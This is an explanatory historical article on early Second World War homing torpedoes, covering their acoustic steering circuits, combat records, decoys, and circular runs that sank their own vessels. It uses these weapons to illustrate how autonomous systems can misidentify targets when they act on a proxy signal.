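# Early homing torpedoes and what they show about target misidentification in autonomous systems

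## What were the first homing torpedoes, and how well did they work?

A torpedo is a self-propelled underwater weapon that carries an explosive charge to a ship or submarine. Nearly all the torpedoes that navies fired before 1943 were straight-running, which means that they held a course and depth the crew had set before firing and did not sense where the target was. In 1943 Germany and the United States began to use homing torpedoes, which steer towards a signal they detect, usually sound, for at least the last part of the run.

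A homing torpedo steered itself using its own instruments, unlike a straight-running torpedo, which ran where a person had aimed it. Sometimes it steered toward a decoy or a friendly ship. The homing torpedo was an early autonomous system, meaning a machine that acts on its own measurements without a person approving each action. It was simple enough that engineers could often work out afterwards why it had turned the way it did. This is much harder with present-day autonomous systems, such as AI-guided drones and software agents.

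### The parts of a torpedo

The English engineer Robert Whitehead built the first successful self-propelled torpedo in 1866, while managing a factory at Fiume on the Adriatic. It ran on compressed air and made 6½ knots over 200 yards, according to Jolie (1978) in *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Torpedo Development*. Whitehead kept secret the mechanism that held the torpedo at its depth. Torpedoes got a gyroscope to keep them on course only at the turn of the century, according to Burke (2017) in *Torpedoes and Their Impact on Naval Warfare*.

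By the 1940s, the main parts of a torpedo had become standard. Naval Ordnance and Gunnery's *Torpedoes* (1957), a chapter of a US Navy textbook, describes them for the Mark 15, a straight-running torpedo that destroyers launched. Its warhead, at the front, holds more than 800 pounds of high explosive. The exploder, a device set into the warhead, fires it. Water flowing past the torpedo turns a small impeller, which over the first few hundred feet lifts the detonator into place and charges an electrical condenser. When the torpedo strikes any solid object, a metal ball rolls forward out of its cup and closes a switch that discharges the condenser through the detonator. Other exploders react to a ship's effect on the magnetic field, so the torpedo can explode beneath a hull without touching it.

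The propulsion system sits behind the warhead. The Mark 15 burned alcohol in compressed air and sprayed water into the flame, producing gas and steam that drove a pair of turbines. Other torpedoes used a battery and an electric motor, which made them slower but quieter.

Two more mechanisms work the rudders. The gyroscope is a spinning wheel whose axis keeps pointing the same way however the hull turns. When the torpedo swings off course, a linkage responds to the angle between the hull and the axis by turning the rudder the other way. The depth gear has a diaphragm, which water pressure pushes in further as the torpedo goes deeper, and a pendulum, which swings when the nose tilts up or down. The diaphragm corrects the depth, and the pendulum keeps the correction from overshooting.

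To aim a torpedo without homing, the crew estimates the target's course, speed and range, works out a collision course and sets the torpedo's gyroscope to follow it. The torpedo does not respond to the target's position, so it misses if the estimate is off or the target turns.

### What homing added

A homing torpedo keeps most of these parts and adds hydrophones, which are underwater microphones, and circuits that turn the rudder towards the side receiving the stronger sound. Designers have compared the possible signals many times and have always returned to sound, according to the Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946*. A passive homing torpedo steers by noise from the target, chiefly from cavitation, the forming and collapsing of bubbles at the propeller blades. An active one sends out pulses of sound and steers by their echoes. Every homing torpedo that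 saw combat in the Second World War was passive.

A homing torpedo has, in effect, a much larger target than one that runs straight, because it only has to pass within hearing distance of the ship. That distance depends on how much noise the ship makes. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American analysis completed after the German surrender, estimates that a ship slowing from 15 knots to 7 cut the homing range to about a fifth. Homing torpedoes were slow, because a torpedo's own noise rises quickly with speed and drowns out the sound it has to follow. The American air-dropped Mark 24 made 12 knots, against 46 for the Mark 14, the main American submarine torpedo, which ran straight.

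The designers of the first homing torpedoes wanted to hit enemy submarines or escorts, but the weapons they could build steered towards noise. The noise was a proxy, a measurable signal that a system acts on in place of the thing its designers mean, and much of the trouble with homing torpedoes came from the mismatch between the noise and the intended target. According to the reference site NavWeaps, the German T5 was designed to home on cavitation noise at around 24.5 kHz, which matched an escort's propellers at 10 to 18 knots. A British escort makes that sound, but so does a device built to imitate one, and a German ship with similar propellers might too.

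Misidentification means treating an object as a valid target when it is not one. A passive homing torpedo could do this without malfunctioning because, as Jolie puts it, the weapons of the period listened for a sound and "indiscriminately attacked the source". Engineers could reduce these errors by adding a second, cruder test. The Mark 24 used depth as a sign that the target was a submarine, and stopped homing if it rose above about 40 feet. This protected friendly ships on the surface, but also protected enemy submarines there.

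### Development, 1936 to 1945

Serious German experiments with homing torpedoes began in 1936. The details are patchy because many records disappeared when the Germans demolished their experimental station at Gotenhafen to keep the Soviets from capturing it. The navy expected a short war and let the work stall between 1939 and 1942. Two types emerged in 1943. The T4 ran at 20 knots, fast enough to use against merchant ships, and at least one U-boat sailed with three of them in July. Its successor, the T5, ran at 24½ knots. The Germans called it Zaunkönig ("wren") and the British called it GNAT.

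The German navy meant the T5 to be used against convoy escorts, the warships that guarded merchant ships. The Allies had known since early 1943 that Germany was producing an acoustic torpedo, but according to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, they had not thought of escorts as its target until prisoners of war told them. U-boats first used the T5 on 20–22 September 1943, against convoys ONS 18 and ON 202 in the North Atlantic.

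The American work started later but went faster. In late 1941 the US Navy asked whether a small homing torpedo, dropped from aircraft, could sink submarines. The National Defense Research Committee, a wartime research agency, held a meeting at Harvard on 10 December 1941. A second meeting two weeks later outlined the requirements. The weapon had to survive a drop from 200 to 300 feet, run at 12 knots for 5 to 15 minutes, carry 100 pounds of explosive and home from as far away as possible. Harvard's Underwater Sound Laboratory and Bell Telephone Laboratories then built competing designs while sharing their results. Bell made 192 test runs in the water between April and October 1942. The first production torpedo arrived in March 1943, named "Mine Mark 24" for secrecy and nicknamed FIDO. On 14 May, 17 months after the first meeting, a US Navy Catalina flying boat used one to sink the German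 submarine U-640.

This chronology is the Naval Submarine League's, and others differ. Jolie dates the project to 1940 and the weapon's debut to July 1943, with the sinking of U-160. Some accounts say the boat sunk on 14 May was U-657. But *Patrol info for U-657*, an entry in the uboat.net database, lists a Catalina attack that day that caused no damage and records U-657 sinking a British ship three days later, which would rule it out. The May date for U-640 looks more credible, since the account names the squadron and the date fits the delivery of 500 torpedoes by that month.

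Three more American types followed, including the Mark 27 and the Mark 28. The Mark 27 was a Mark 24 adapted for submarines to fire at escorts. Its depth switch was reversed so that it would not attack the submarine beneath it. The Mark 28 was a full-size torpedo. For the first 1,000 yards, called the enabling run, it steered by gyroscope, and its seeker had no control.

The Mark 32 used active homing. General Electric's version made a successful sound-controlled run in February 1944 and did well in tests against target submarines from July, but only about ten existed when the war ended, and none saw combat. Active homing removed some limits of passive homing, which worked poorly against a slow ship or a submarine sitting on the bottom. But the torpedo's pulse also echoed from the surface, the seabed and the water between, and this reverberation could act as a false target. To counter this,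 the designers blanked the receiver just after each pulse and raised its sensitivity gradually as the echoes died away.

### The combat record

The American figures below are Jolie's, and the T5 hits come from *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*.

| Type | Launched from | Intended target | Number fired | Credited result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 24 | Aircraft | Submerged submarines | About 340, of which 204 at submarines | 37 sunk, 18 damaged |
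| Mark 27 | Submarines | Escorts | About 106 | 33 hits: 24 sunk, 9 damaged |
| Mark 28 | Submarines | Surface ships | About 14 | 4 hits |
| T5 | Submarines | Escorts | No firm total | 51 probable hits |

The Mark 24 sank 37 submarines in 204 launches, a rate of 18 per cent. Jolie gives a rate of 9.5 per cent for aircraft attacks with depth charges. The Mark 24 was probably the better weapon, but the comparison is loose because the two weapons did not face the same targets. The Mark 24 could home only on a submerged submarine, while aircraft also used depth charges against submarines on the surface.

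For the comparison, Jolie prefers a still higher figure of 22 per cent, from 31 sinkings in 142 attacks by American forces, and attributes it to better training. That figure is less trustworthy, because another breakdown of the same 37 sinkings lists 31 German submarines and six Japanese ones, which suggests that somebody mistook a count by the victim's nationality for a count by the attacker's. The totals also do not show what the other 136 torpedoes were launched at, so they cannot reveal mistakes by the aircrews. The US Navy considered the weapon so effective that it cut its order of about 10,000.

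The Mark 27 hit with nearly one shot in three, and against escorts a single one did as well as a salvo of larger straight-running torpedoes. The Mark 28 hit with four of 14 shots, or 29 per cent, which is practically the same rate. Jolie treats this result as disappointing and blames poor training and users' tendency to think that homing would correct any error in aiming, but 14 shots are too few to support much of a conclusion either way. The remark about users is still interesting because it describes how people treat a weapon that corrects itself.

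The T5's record is much less certain. Its 51 probable hits up to 8 May 1945 comprise 32 on antisubmarine ships and 19 on merchant ships. Allied analysts worked mainly from ships that had been hit, so they usually could not count misses, and they had to judge whether a T5 or a straight-running torpedo had caused a given explosion. Within those limits, the pattern is plausible for a weapon meant to be used against escorts, since T5s accounted for 40 per cent of the torpedo incidents involving antisubmarine ships and only 7 per cent of those involving merchant ships.

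T5s were also less deadly when they hit. Of the antisubmarine ships they struck, 44 per cent sank, compared with 84 per cent for other torpedoes. The American analysts connected this with the place of impact, since 63 per cent of the T5 hits on these ships were near the stern, where crews could often contain the damage. A torpedo that steers towards propeller noise tends to hit near the propellers.

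German claims are a poor check on these numbers. After the September 1943 battle, a German War Order claimed 12 escorts sunk and three damaged. The Allies had lost three, and a fourth was damaged. According to the American analysis, acoustic torpedoes made at least three of those four hits. Several ships reported torpedoes exploding in their wakes, and a U-boat crew listening from a distance may well have mistaken such an explosion for a hit.

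There is also no agreed number of firings. The hobby database WW2DB lists more than 700 T5s fired and 77 ships lost, while the percentages in the American analysis imply about 29 sinkings. The American analysts lacked complete German records and may have missed many hits, but WW2DB's later count is no better documented. Any combination of these figures gives a hit rate of roughly one shot in ten.

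### Four kinds of failure

Those misses, and the failures of other torpedoes of the period, had different causes, and four kinds of failure need separate names.

- A steering failure is a breakdown of the steering itself. A rudder jams or a gyroscope fails, and the torpedo goes somewhere nobody intended. It can happen to any torpedo.
- A false target is a wrong object that happens to satisfy the proxy. The British carrier HMS Biter had this experience when a homing torpedo chased her, which produced the line "Biter bitten by FIDO".
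- A decoy is an object that an enemy supplies in order to satisfy the proxy. By the end of 1943 Allied escorts had noisemakers, devices louder than the ship, to tow about 200 yards astern.
- A dud reaches the right target and fails to explode. The American analysts thought that many T5s were probably duds, as one would expect of a new and complicated device.

Only false targets and decoys involve misidentification. Better workmanship can fix mechanical failures such as a jammed rudder or a faulty exploder. It won't stop a torpedo from following a noisemaker, and may even make it do so more reliably, because the torpedo is working as its builders intended.

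Several of the best-known torpedo failures of the war had nothing to do with homing. The torpedo that circled back and sank the American submarine USS Tang in October 1944 was a Mark 18, which Naval Ordnance and Gunnery lists as a nonhoming type. The Mark 14, whose faults caused the American torpedo scandal, also ran straight. Another Naval Submarine League article places the early-war trouble with depth control and exploders in the submarines' straight-running torpedoes. The German torpedo crisis at the start of the war came before any homing type was in service. These failures are evidence about mechanical reliability and testing, and only the pursuit of HMS Biter and the T5s that went after noisemakers bear on misidentification.

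In a circular run, a torpedo turns back towards the vessel that fired it. A straight-running torpedo does this only if it is broken or was set wrongly. A homing torpedo can also do it because its own submarine is the loudest thing within range. Either kind of cause would look much the same to the crew.

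## How did a homing torpedo choose what to steer towards?

A passive homing torpedo turned towards the stronger sound. The German T5 is the easiest example to follow because the US Navy captured two aboard the submarine U-505 on 4 June 1944 and engineers took them apart. Until then the Allies had relied mostly on prisoners' descriptions. Analysts rebuilt the hydrophones of the older T4 from one prisoner's account, assumed that the round-nosed T5 used the same ones, and concluded that it responded best at about 5 kHz. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* reports that the captured torpedoes responded best at 27½ kHz. NavWeaps gives a similar design figure, 24.5 kHz, but the measurement deserves more trust because the Allies got the same value from parts of a second model found in France.

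### The T5's run, step by step

The crew aimed a T5 much as they aimed a straight-running torpedo, by setting its gyroscope for a collision course. The hydrophones did not control the rudder for the first 500 metres, called the enabling run, mainly so that the torpedo would not home on its own U-boat. At 24½ knots, this run took about 40 seconds. The American analysts give 30 seconds, which does not fit the speed. They worked out the length of the run from a firing table that the Allies had recovered from a U-boat scuttled off India. The table's minimum firing ranges left the target's propellers at least 200 metres ahead of the torpedo at the end of this run, so that the noise would come from a direction in which the hydrophones were sensitive.

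The torpedo then kept to its gyro course until it picked up enough sound to trigger a turn. Its plastic nose held two hydrophones in liquid, and rubber horns pointed one 30 degrees to the left of the bow and the other 30 degrees to the right. Each hydrophone fed a separate electrical channel, and a switch connected the two channels alternately to a single amplifier, 108 times a second. The torpedo moved only about 12 centimetres in each cycle, so the two readings were effectively simultaneous.

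If both channels carried the same signal, switching between them did not change the amplifier's output. If the port signal was stronger, the output rose when the switch connected port and fell when it connected starboard. This produced a ripple at 108 cycles a second, and its timing relative to the switch showed which side had the stronger signal. Two amplifiers never match perfectly, and if the port one were slightly stronger, the circuit would register a permanent excess of sound to port. Using a single amplifier for both channels avoided this problem. According to the Naval Submarine League, American designers had the same problem and adopted the same solution.

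In the last step, the rudder moved only when one channel exceeded the other by the differential, which for ship noise was 2 to 3 decibels in the captured torpedoes (3 decibels is a doubling of power). The rudder then went hard over to the stronger side and stayed there until the other channel had the same excess. Engineers call this flip-flop or bang-bang control. Because it allows no gentle turns, a T5 following a ship swung from side to side across the line to its target.

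The differential was a compromise. The American analysts had to guess its value in 1943 and chose 3 dB. They reasoned that with a smaller value, random changes in the background noise or in how the water carried the ship's sound could throw the rudder over needlessly. A larger value would prevent this, but the torpedo would have to come closer to a ship before responding to it.

### The sensitivity pattern

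The circuit could determine a sound's direction only because each channel was more sensitive on its own side. In the captured T5s, the two channels' responses to the same sound differed by about 12 dB when it came from between 20 and 125 degrees off the bow. That was far more than the differential needed to turn the rudder, so noise from a ship anywhere in this sector would turn it the right way, provided the noise stood out from the background.

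The two patterns met straight ahead, so the difference there was zero, as it should be, because a torpedo that already points at its target needs no correction. Behind the torpedo, the response fell to 42 dB below its maximum. Sound pressure halves, a loss of 6 dB, each time the distance doubles, so a ship astern would have to be more than a hundred times closer than one off the bow to produce the same signal. The designers made the hydrophones so insensitive in that direction because the torpedo's own propellers were at that end.

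In the T4 hydrophones that the analysts had rebuilt, each channel had a second peak about 60 degrees off the opposite bow. Beyond 60 degrees, the two channels' patterns stayed within 7 dB of each other and crossed at random. With a small differential, such a torpedo might have turned to port when its target was well round on the starboard side. The error would have been in direction, even though the target was genuine and the electronics were working correctly. This evidence comes from a reconstruction, however, and does not establish that any T4 behaved this way at sea.

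Equal signals in the two channels were therefore ambiguous. The target might be dead ahead or somewhere astern, or there might be no target in range and only background noise.

### Why the circuit used a ratio

The loudness of a ship's noise at the torpedo changes enormously during an attack. By the inverse-distance rule, the noise has 400 times as much power at 30 yards as at 600 yards. It also varies between ships and with a ship's speed. Before they had seen a T5, the analysts concluded that no control based on the absolute strength of the signals could cope with this variation. That ruled out a simpler design that turned the rudder whenever one side became loud enough.

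With a single source and little background noise, the difference in decibels between the two channels depends only on the source's bearing, so it can be used to control the rudder. If a ship's distance halves while its bearing stays the same, both channels gain 6 dB and the difference between them does not change. In the T5, an automatic volume control also adjusted the amplifier to the strength of the incoming sound.

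But steering by this ratio discarded information about how far away the source was and how much noise it made, because a quiet ship nearby and a loud one far off could give exactly the same ratio.

### A worked example with two sources

When there was more than one sound source in the water, the circuit still compared only two totals. *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* gives an example, using a sensitivity pattern that the analysts had assumed before the capture. All levels in the example are relative to an arbitrary reference, so a negative number means a signal weaker than the reference.

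The first source, to starboard, produces −12 dB in the port channel and +2 dB in the starboard channel. The second, to port, is 10 dB louder at source and produces +8 dB in the port channel and −3 dB in the starboard channel. Decibels are logarithmic, so each level must be converted to a power, 10^(dB/10), before the two sources are added in each channel. The analysts' rule, which takes the square root of the sum of the squared voltages, gives the same result.

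| | Port channel | Starboard channel |
|---|---|---|
| Source to starboard | −12 dB = 0.06 | +2 dB = 1.58 |
| Louder source to port | +8 dB = 6.31 | −3 dB = 0.50 |
| Total power | 6.37 | 2.09 |
| Total in decibels | about 8.0 dB | about 3.2 dB |

The signal in the port channel is just under 5 dB stronger than the signal in the starboard channel. A difference of 3 dB is enough to put the rudder hard to port, so the torpedo turns towards the louder source.

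By itself, the starboard source would have made the starboard channel 14 dB louder than the port channel and turned the torpedo firmly to starboard. With the louder source present, it only reduced the port channel's lead from 11 dB to 5 dB. The circuit held one value for each side, so it never registered two separate objects or chose between them.

With flip-flop control, the torpedo's next movement can depend on its last one as well as on the sounds it is receiving. If the port source in the example were 5 dB quieter, the port channel would lead by less than 1 dB. That difference is too small to move the rudder, so the torpedo would keep turning in whichever direction it was already turning. The same happens whenever the port source is between about 2.3 and 9.2 dB quieter than in the original example.

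The addition rule assumes fairly steady noise, such as a propeller's. The analysts expected it to fail for a noise like a grenade exploding ten times a second.

### The pursuit curve

The gyro course pointed ahead of the ship, to the place where the crew expected it to be when the torpedo arrived. Once sound took over, the torpedo pointed at the place the noise was coming from at that moment. It made no estimate of the ship's course or speed, so as the ship moved on the torpedo had to keep turning after it. The resulting path is a pursuit curve. (The American analysts call it a tractrix, a name that strictly belongs to the path of an object dragged along on a string of fixed length.)

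The shape of the curve depends on k, the ship's speed divided by the torpedo's. Let θ be the torpedo's bearing from the ship's propellers, with 0 degrees directly ahead of the ship and 180 degrees directly astern, and let y₀ be the distance at which the torpedo comes abeam, when θ is 90 degrees. Its distance r at any other bearing is then

r = y₀ / [sin θ × tan(θ/2)^(1/k)]

As the range r shrinks, the angle θ grows towards 180 degrees, so a chase that begins anywhere but dead ahead tends to finish behind the ship. For a 15-knot escort and a 24½-knot T5, k is about 0.61, and a torpedo 300 yards away when abeam is 70 yards away by the time it is within 30 degrees of dead astern. This geometry explains the many T5 hits near the stern.

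The formula assumes that the torpedo can turn sharply enough to stay on the curve. This requires a turning radius of r / (k sin θ), but the captured T5s could not turn on a radius smaller than 80 yards. Against the 15-knot escort, a torpedo that comes abeam at much less than about 100 yards eventually cannot keep its nose on the propellers, so it swings wide and crosses behind the ship. The analysts expected this on the first pass in most shots from forward of the beam. They added that the torpedo might be following collapsing bubbles in the wake, somewhat behind the propellers, in which case even perfect steering would take it astern of the ship.

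British intelligence had reached much the same conclusions without a T5 to measure. U-boat Archive's *German U-Boat Torpedoes and Mines*, a transcription of a wartime British handbook, describes the T5 closing on a pursuit curve, crossing the target's track close behind the source of the sound, and then turning back for another attempt. It gives the turning circle as about 150 yards across, compared with the 160 yards the Americans later measured.

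Flip-flop control made the torpedo's path even less direct. In October 1944, American crews ran the captured torpedoes against a 16-knot destroyer escort. On approaches from astern, the ship was seldom more than 20 degrees off the torpedo's bow, but even this small weave cut the torpedo's effective speed from 24½ knots on a straight course to about 19½. A ship making 20 knots could therefore stay ahead of a T5 chasing it from behind.

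### What happened when the signal was lost

After a torpedo had crossed behind the ship, the ship might lie behind the torpedo, where the hydrophone channels gave no useful difference. A torpedo that then straightened out or returned to its gyro course would run away from the ship and never detect it again, whereas one that kept turning would eventually point its hydrophones at the ship. For this reason, the American analysts guessed that the T5 used flip-flop control well before they could examine the inside of one. They calculated that a torpedo that kept circling would hit an unsuspecting ship by its third pass. This assumed a working torpedo and a ship without countermeasures, so the much poorer results in combat do not refute the calculation.

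A brief burst of noise might start the torpedo turning before it was close enough to receive a steady signal. If the ship was moving away, the torpedo would then keep circling as the distance between them grew. To deal with this, the Germans gave the crew two settings to choose from before firing.

The WS setting was for shots from within 90 degrees of the target's bow. A torpedo on WS stayed in its tightest turn when the difference between the channels disappeared. A false start did less harm on these shots, because the ship's own movement was likely to bring it within range. The NS setting was for shots from behind. A torpedo on NS went back to its original gyro course if it received no difference for several seconds, and turned again if the difference returned. From behind, the torpedo could usually hold the pursuit curve without overshooting, and going back to the gyro course kept it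 moving after the ship.

The crew chose the setting in advance, guessing what silence in the comparison would mean. WS suited a ship the torpedo had just passed, and NS suited one it had not yet reached.

Inventors had seen the difficulty decades earlier. In *Means for automatically steering torpedoes or the like*, a patent application filed in November 1910, Leon proposed disconnecting the gyroscope, temporarily or permanently, when the sound receivers began to operate. Leon also aimed to limit the effect of temporary sounds on the torpedo's path. The German settings offered versions of both temporary disconnection (NS, which gave control back to the gyroscope) and permanent disconnection (WS, which did not).

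WS seems to have been the standard setting for emergencies. U-boat Archive's *Current Order No. 63* (1943), a translated instruction from the U-boat command, requires crews to keep a bow tube and a stern tube ready at night, loaded with T5s if possible, and gives the setting as "steering West-South". That phrase makes little sense as a compass direction and is probably a translator's expansion of WS. The setting would suit an emergency, since a warship that surprised a U-boat at night was usually coming towards it.

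### How the Mark 24 differed

The American Mark 24 had to find submerged submarines, so it needed to steer up and down as well as left and right. It carried four hydrophones round the middle of its body, on the left, right, top and bottom. The torpedo's hull blocked some of the sound arriving from the far side, and this acoustic shadow provided the difference in strength that the T5 got by pointing its hydrophones apart. (Early examples had the receivers on the nose, and the makers moved them to the sides during production.)

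In the Bell Telephone Laboratories version, the circuit amplified the left and right signals, converted them to steady voltages and subtracted one from the other. It then combined the result with a voltage that represented the rudder's current angle, and a motor turned the rudder until the sum was zero. This was proportional control, in which a larger difference between the two sides produced a larger rudder angle. As the torpedo turned to face the sound, the rudder moved back towards the centre. SMECC's *Early 'Smart Bombs' At Bell Labs*, an engineer's recollection of the project, calls the electronics "not too complicated" and explains briefly that the rudder turned in whichever direction would equalize the two signals.

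The Naval Submarine League reports that Harvard's analysis and experiments found the cruder method, a rudder that is always hard over, just as good as proportional control. The American analysts took a similar view of the T5. They thought a graduated rudder would reduce its weave, which they expected to be no more than 10 or 20 degrees anyway. But they didn't think this would make up for the bow shots the torpedo would lose if it straightened out whenever the difference vanished.

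The vertical circuit was a copy of the horizontal one with two more inputs, a depth gauge and a pendulum that measured the torpedo's tilt. These held the torpedo at a fixed depth until it received a strong enough sound, and they took over again if it rose above its 40-foot ceiling. The T5 ran at a depth the crew had set and homed only from side to side.

*Torpedo control circuit*, an American patent for a torpedo with the same arrangement of hydrophones, describes electronic gates that transfer the rudder from the gyroscope, and the elevator from the depth control, only when the signal reaches a chosen strength. Absolute loudness, which the comparison between channels was designed to avoid, thus determined whether sound would steer the torpedo at all, and the differences between opposite hydrophones determined where it went. The gates opened whether a sound was strong because its source was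 near or because its source was powerful.

### What set the homing range

The homing range was the greatest distance at which a ship's noise could move the rudder. It depended on how the ship's noise compared with the background noise, much of which came from the torpedo itself. When the ship was far away, the background noise filled both channels about equally. As the torpedo got closer, the ship's noise built up in one channel until that channel's level exceeded the other's by the differential needed to move the rudder.

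If the ship adds almost nothing to the far channel, a differential of 3 dB means that the total power in the near channel is twice the background, so the ship's noise has to be as strong as the background. A differential of 7 dB, which the rebuilt T4 hydrophones would have needed to rule out wrong turns, requires the ship's noise to be four times as strong as the background. Since the power of the noise falls with the square of distance, making wrong turns rarer in this way would have halved the distance at which the torpedo could steer towards a ship.

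Slowing a ship from 15 knots to 7 cut the range at which the torpedo could detect it to a fifth, which corresponds to a 25-fold drop in noise power at the frequencies the torpedo received. Engineers also tried masking a ship's propellers with bubbles, but this had less effect, halving the range at best in trials.

The designers could also extend the range by making the torpedo quieter, through electric motors, low speed or a greater running depth. The T5's magnetic exploder let crews set it to run as much as 10 feet below the target's keel, and the analysts expected the greater depth to reduce its noise considerably. According to another Naval Submarine League article, American engineers tried to put the Mark 24's homing system into the Mark 16, but that torpedo's hydrogen peroxide engine was too loud for the system to work. A higher listening frequency would have sharpened the sensitivity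 pattern, but above about 40 kHz seawater absorbs enough sound to shorten the range again.

Estimates of the T5's actual homing range vary widely. The British handbook gives about 300 yards against an escort at 15 knots. In the American trials, one torpedo steered directly for a 16-knot ship as soon as its seeker came on at 600 yards, and another left its gyro course at about 1,500 yards, which the analysts thought might have been a fluke. The trials are better evidence than the British estimate, but they included only three runs of this kind. Even when the torpedo, the class of ship and its speed were known, the analysts considered the range uncertain within a factor of three, because individual ships and sea conditions differed so much.

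The range also depended on bearing. It was greatest where one channel was much more sensitive than the other and fell to zero directly ahead, where even a very loud ship produced no difference between the channels. A torpedo pointing straight at a ship therefore kept going straight, as it would have with no ship there.

### What the circuit never measured

The T5 turned its rudder according to the difference between two sound levels in one frequency band. The Mark 24 also used a second such difference, a loudness threshold and its own depth. Several things that mattered to the people who fired these weapons were not inputs to either circuit.

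- **Nationality.** Nothing in propeller noise marks a ship as friendly or hostile. The crew had to settle that question before firing, and Current Order No. 63 forbade them to fire at any U-boat they had not definitely identified as an enemy. Once the torpedo had left the tube, their identification had no further influence on where it went. U-boats also had to protect themselves by being quiet: U-boat Archive's *Current Order No. 67* (1944) limits them to 3 knots when firing a T5.
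- **Type of ship.** Escorts were not the only vessels a homing torpedo could hear. Harvard's engineers lost an early Mark 24 when it turned towards a distant fishing boat during a test and kept going. A fisherman found it on the seabed after the war, with its homing system still working.
- **Size.** A small ship moving fast could be louder than a large one moving slowly. The comparison between channels discarded loudness in any case, and with it any indication of distance.
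- **Intent.** An escort hurrying to attack a U-boat sounds the same as one hurrying to rescue survivors.

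## Did torpedoes attack the vessels that fired them?

Torpedoes did sometimes attack the vessels that fired them. The firmest evidence comes from eyewitnesses to steering failures in torpedoes that had no acoustic homing. The evidence that working homing torpedoes followed noise from their own side is weaker. It consists mostly of U-boats that disappeared with everyone aboard, and in most of those cases nobody can be sure that a torpedo was involved.

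### The loss of USS Tang

The American submarine USS Tang sank in the Formosa Strait on the night of 24 October 1944, when her last torpedo came back and hit her. The US Navy's damage report, transcribed in ibiblio's *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, relies on accounts from the nine survivors. Her commander, Richard O'Kane, wrote his from memory about a year later, after his release from a Japanese prison camp. He had been on the bridge, where the torpedo's path was visible, but nobody recovered any part of the torpedo. The report is therefore good evidence of what the torpedo did but provides little evidence of why.

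All of Tang's torpedoes on this patrol were electric, straight-running Mark 18s. She carried 24, and 22 of the first 23 hit, according to the Navy Department Library's *Tang (SS 306)*. With two left, she withdrew 10,000 yards from the Japanese escorts, and the crew spent about an hour checking both torpedoes. They pulled them partway out of the tubes, ventilated the batteries, inspected the gyroscopes and confirmed that the steering gear moved freely. Tang then crept back towards a transport she had already crippled. She fired one torpedo from about 900 yards, and it ran straight. She then fired the other.

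The second torpedo turned sharply left as soon as it left the tube. It broke the surface and porpoised, leaving a phosphorescent wake that the men on the bridge could follow through half a circle. Tang went to emergency speed and tried to swing clear, but this only moved the point of impact farther aft. The torpedo struck her port side about 20 seconds after firing. Its 570 pounds of explosive had the force of about 850 pounds of TNT.

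The Mark 18 had a safeguard against exploding close to its own submarine. An impeller armed the exploder after the torpedo had run about 200 yards, which took 12 seconds at 29 knots. The torpedo that hit Tang ran for 20 seconds and covered about 325 yards, so it was armed for the last eight seconds. The impeller measured how far the torpedo had travelled through the water, which equals its distance from the submarine only if it runs straight, so the safeguard depended on the steering it was supposed to back up. With an arming distance of 350 yards, this torpedo would have struck Tang without exploding, and the longer setting would not have interfered with any of the shots Tang took that night, which were all from 600 yards or more. But a torpedo that turned in a wider circle would still have armed before hitting the submarine.

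### Tullibee and the near misses

USS Tullibee sank on 26 March 1944, seven months before Tang. The damage report on ibiblio cautiously states in a footnote that there is evidence of a similar circular run. Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, a US Navy history, treats the circular run as established but gives the type of torpedo as unknown. In *The Fate Of The U-869 Reexamined, Part III*, Chatterton, Kohler and Yurga (2009), three divers who have studied wartime torpedo accidents, narrow it to a Mark 14, 18 or 23, all straight-running types. The first homing Mark 27s did not leave the factory until June, so if Tullibee's own torpedo sank her, it is safe to count the loss as a steering failure. The evidence is weaker than for Tang because Tullibee had only one survivor.

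The divers also list at least ten American submarines that escaped a circling torpedo. In March 1943, one of USS Trigger's own torpedoes passed directly over her engine room. USS Greenling fired two torpedoes in an attack in October 1942, and both came back and passed close by. Most of these cases are unexplained, but USS Sargo's crew found the cause of theirs. A month before Greenling's escape, one of Sargo's torpedoes circled and exploded off her stern, and a torpedoman then found its gyroscope still in the storage can.

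Several of these submarines escaped by diving, because a straight-running torpedo stays at its set depth and passes over a submarine below it. Tang was on the surface and could not dive in the 20 seconds she had. Some of the reports rest only on what a crew heard through the hull, so a few may be mistaken, but there are too many to dismiss. Surface ships had the problem as well. The British cruiser Trinidad hit herself with a torpedo that killed 32 of her crew, and investigators suspected that extreme cold had affected its gyroscope. According to Cox, the US Navy never completely fixed the Mark 14's tendency to circle, although no American submarine is known to have been sunk by a circling Mark 14.

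The German T5 also had a gyroscope and a rudder that could fail, so even if a U-boat certainly sank itself with a T5, that would not prove the torpedo had homed on it.

### How a working seeker could find its own boat

When a T5's seeker switched on at the end of the enabling run, the U-boat that had fired it lay behind it, where its hydrophones could detect almost nothing. The torpedo could home on the U-boat only after something else had turned it. It might turn in response to the target or a brief noise, or it might cross behind the target and keep circling, as it did on the WS setting. Once it had turned far enough for its hydrophones to pick up the U-boat well, it would steer for the boat if the boat's noise was the strongest reaching it. The NS setting should have been safer, because the torpedo went back to a gyro course that led away from the U-boat.

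A surfaced U-boat could be loud enough to attract its own torpedo. The U-boat command's war diary, translated as U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, states that the T5 could be used against ships making between 10 and 18 knots. The common Type VII U-boat could make about 17½ knots on the surface, which is within those limits. Submerged, it could make only about 7½ knots and was under orders not to exceed 3 when firing a T5. The risk was therefore greatest for a boat attacking on the surface, as U-boats preferred to do against convoys at night.

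The command knew about the danger from the beginning. In its diary entry of 24 September 1943, just after the T5's first battle, it wrote that boats had to dive after firing to protect themselves. It mentioned no boat that had been hit, and the warning seems to be based on the torpedo's design.

### The U-boats that disappeared

Much of the case for actual losses comes from a conversation that Chatterton and colleagues had with Robert Coppock, a U-boat expert at the British Ministry of Defence who had helped take custody of the German archives in 1945. Coppock told them that the U-boat command had twice warned commanders to dive deep after firing a T5. He also implied that his office knew of five boats hit by their own torpedoes, and believed that in every case the torpedo was a T5 and struck amidships. For the warnings, the divers cite the September entry and an order of 26 January 1944.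 Both are in the war diary, but neither mentions a loss. No comparable record supports the five cases, and the article does not match them to particular boats.

It does list four U-boats as probable victims of circling torpedoes: U-47, U-305, U-377 and U-972. U-47 disappeared in March 1941, two years before any German homing torpedo went to sea, so if her own torpedo sank her, a steering fault must have made it circle.

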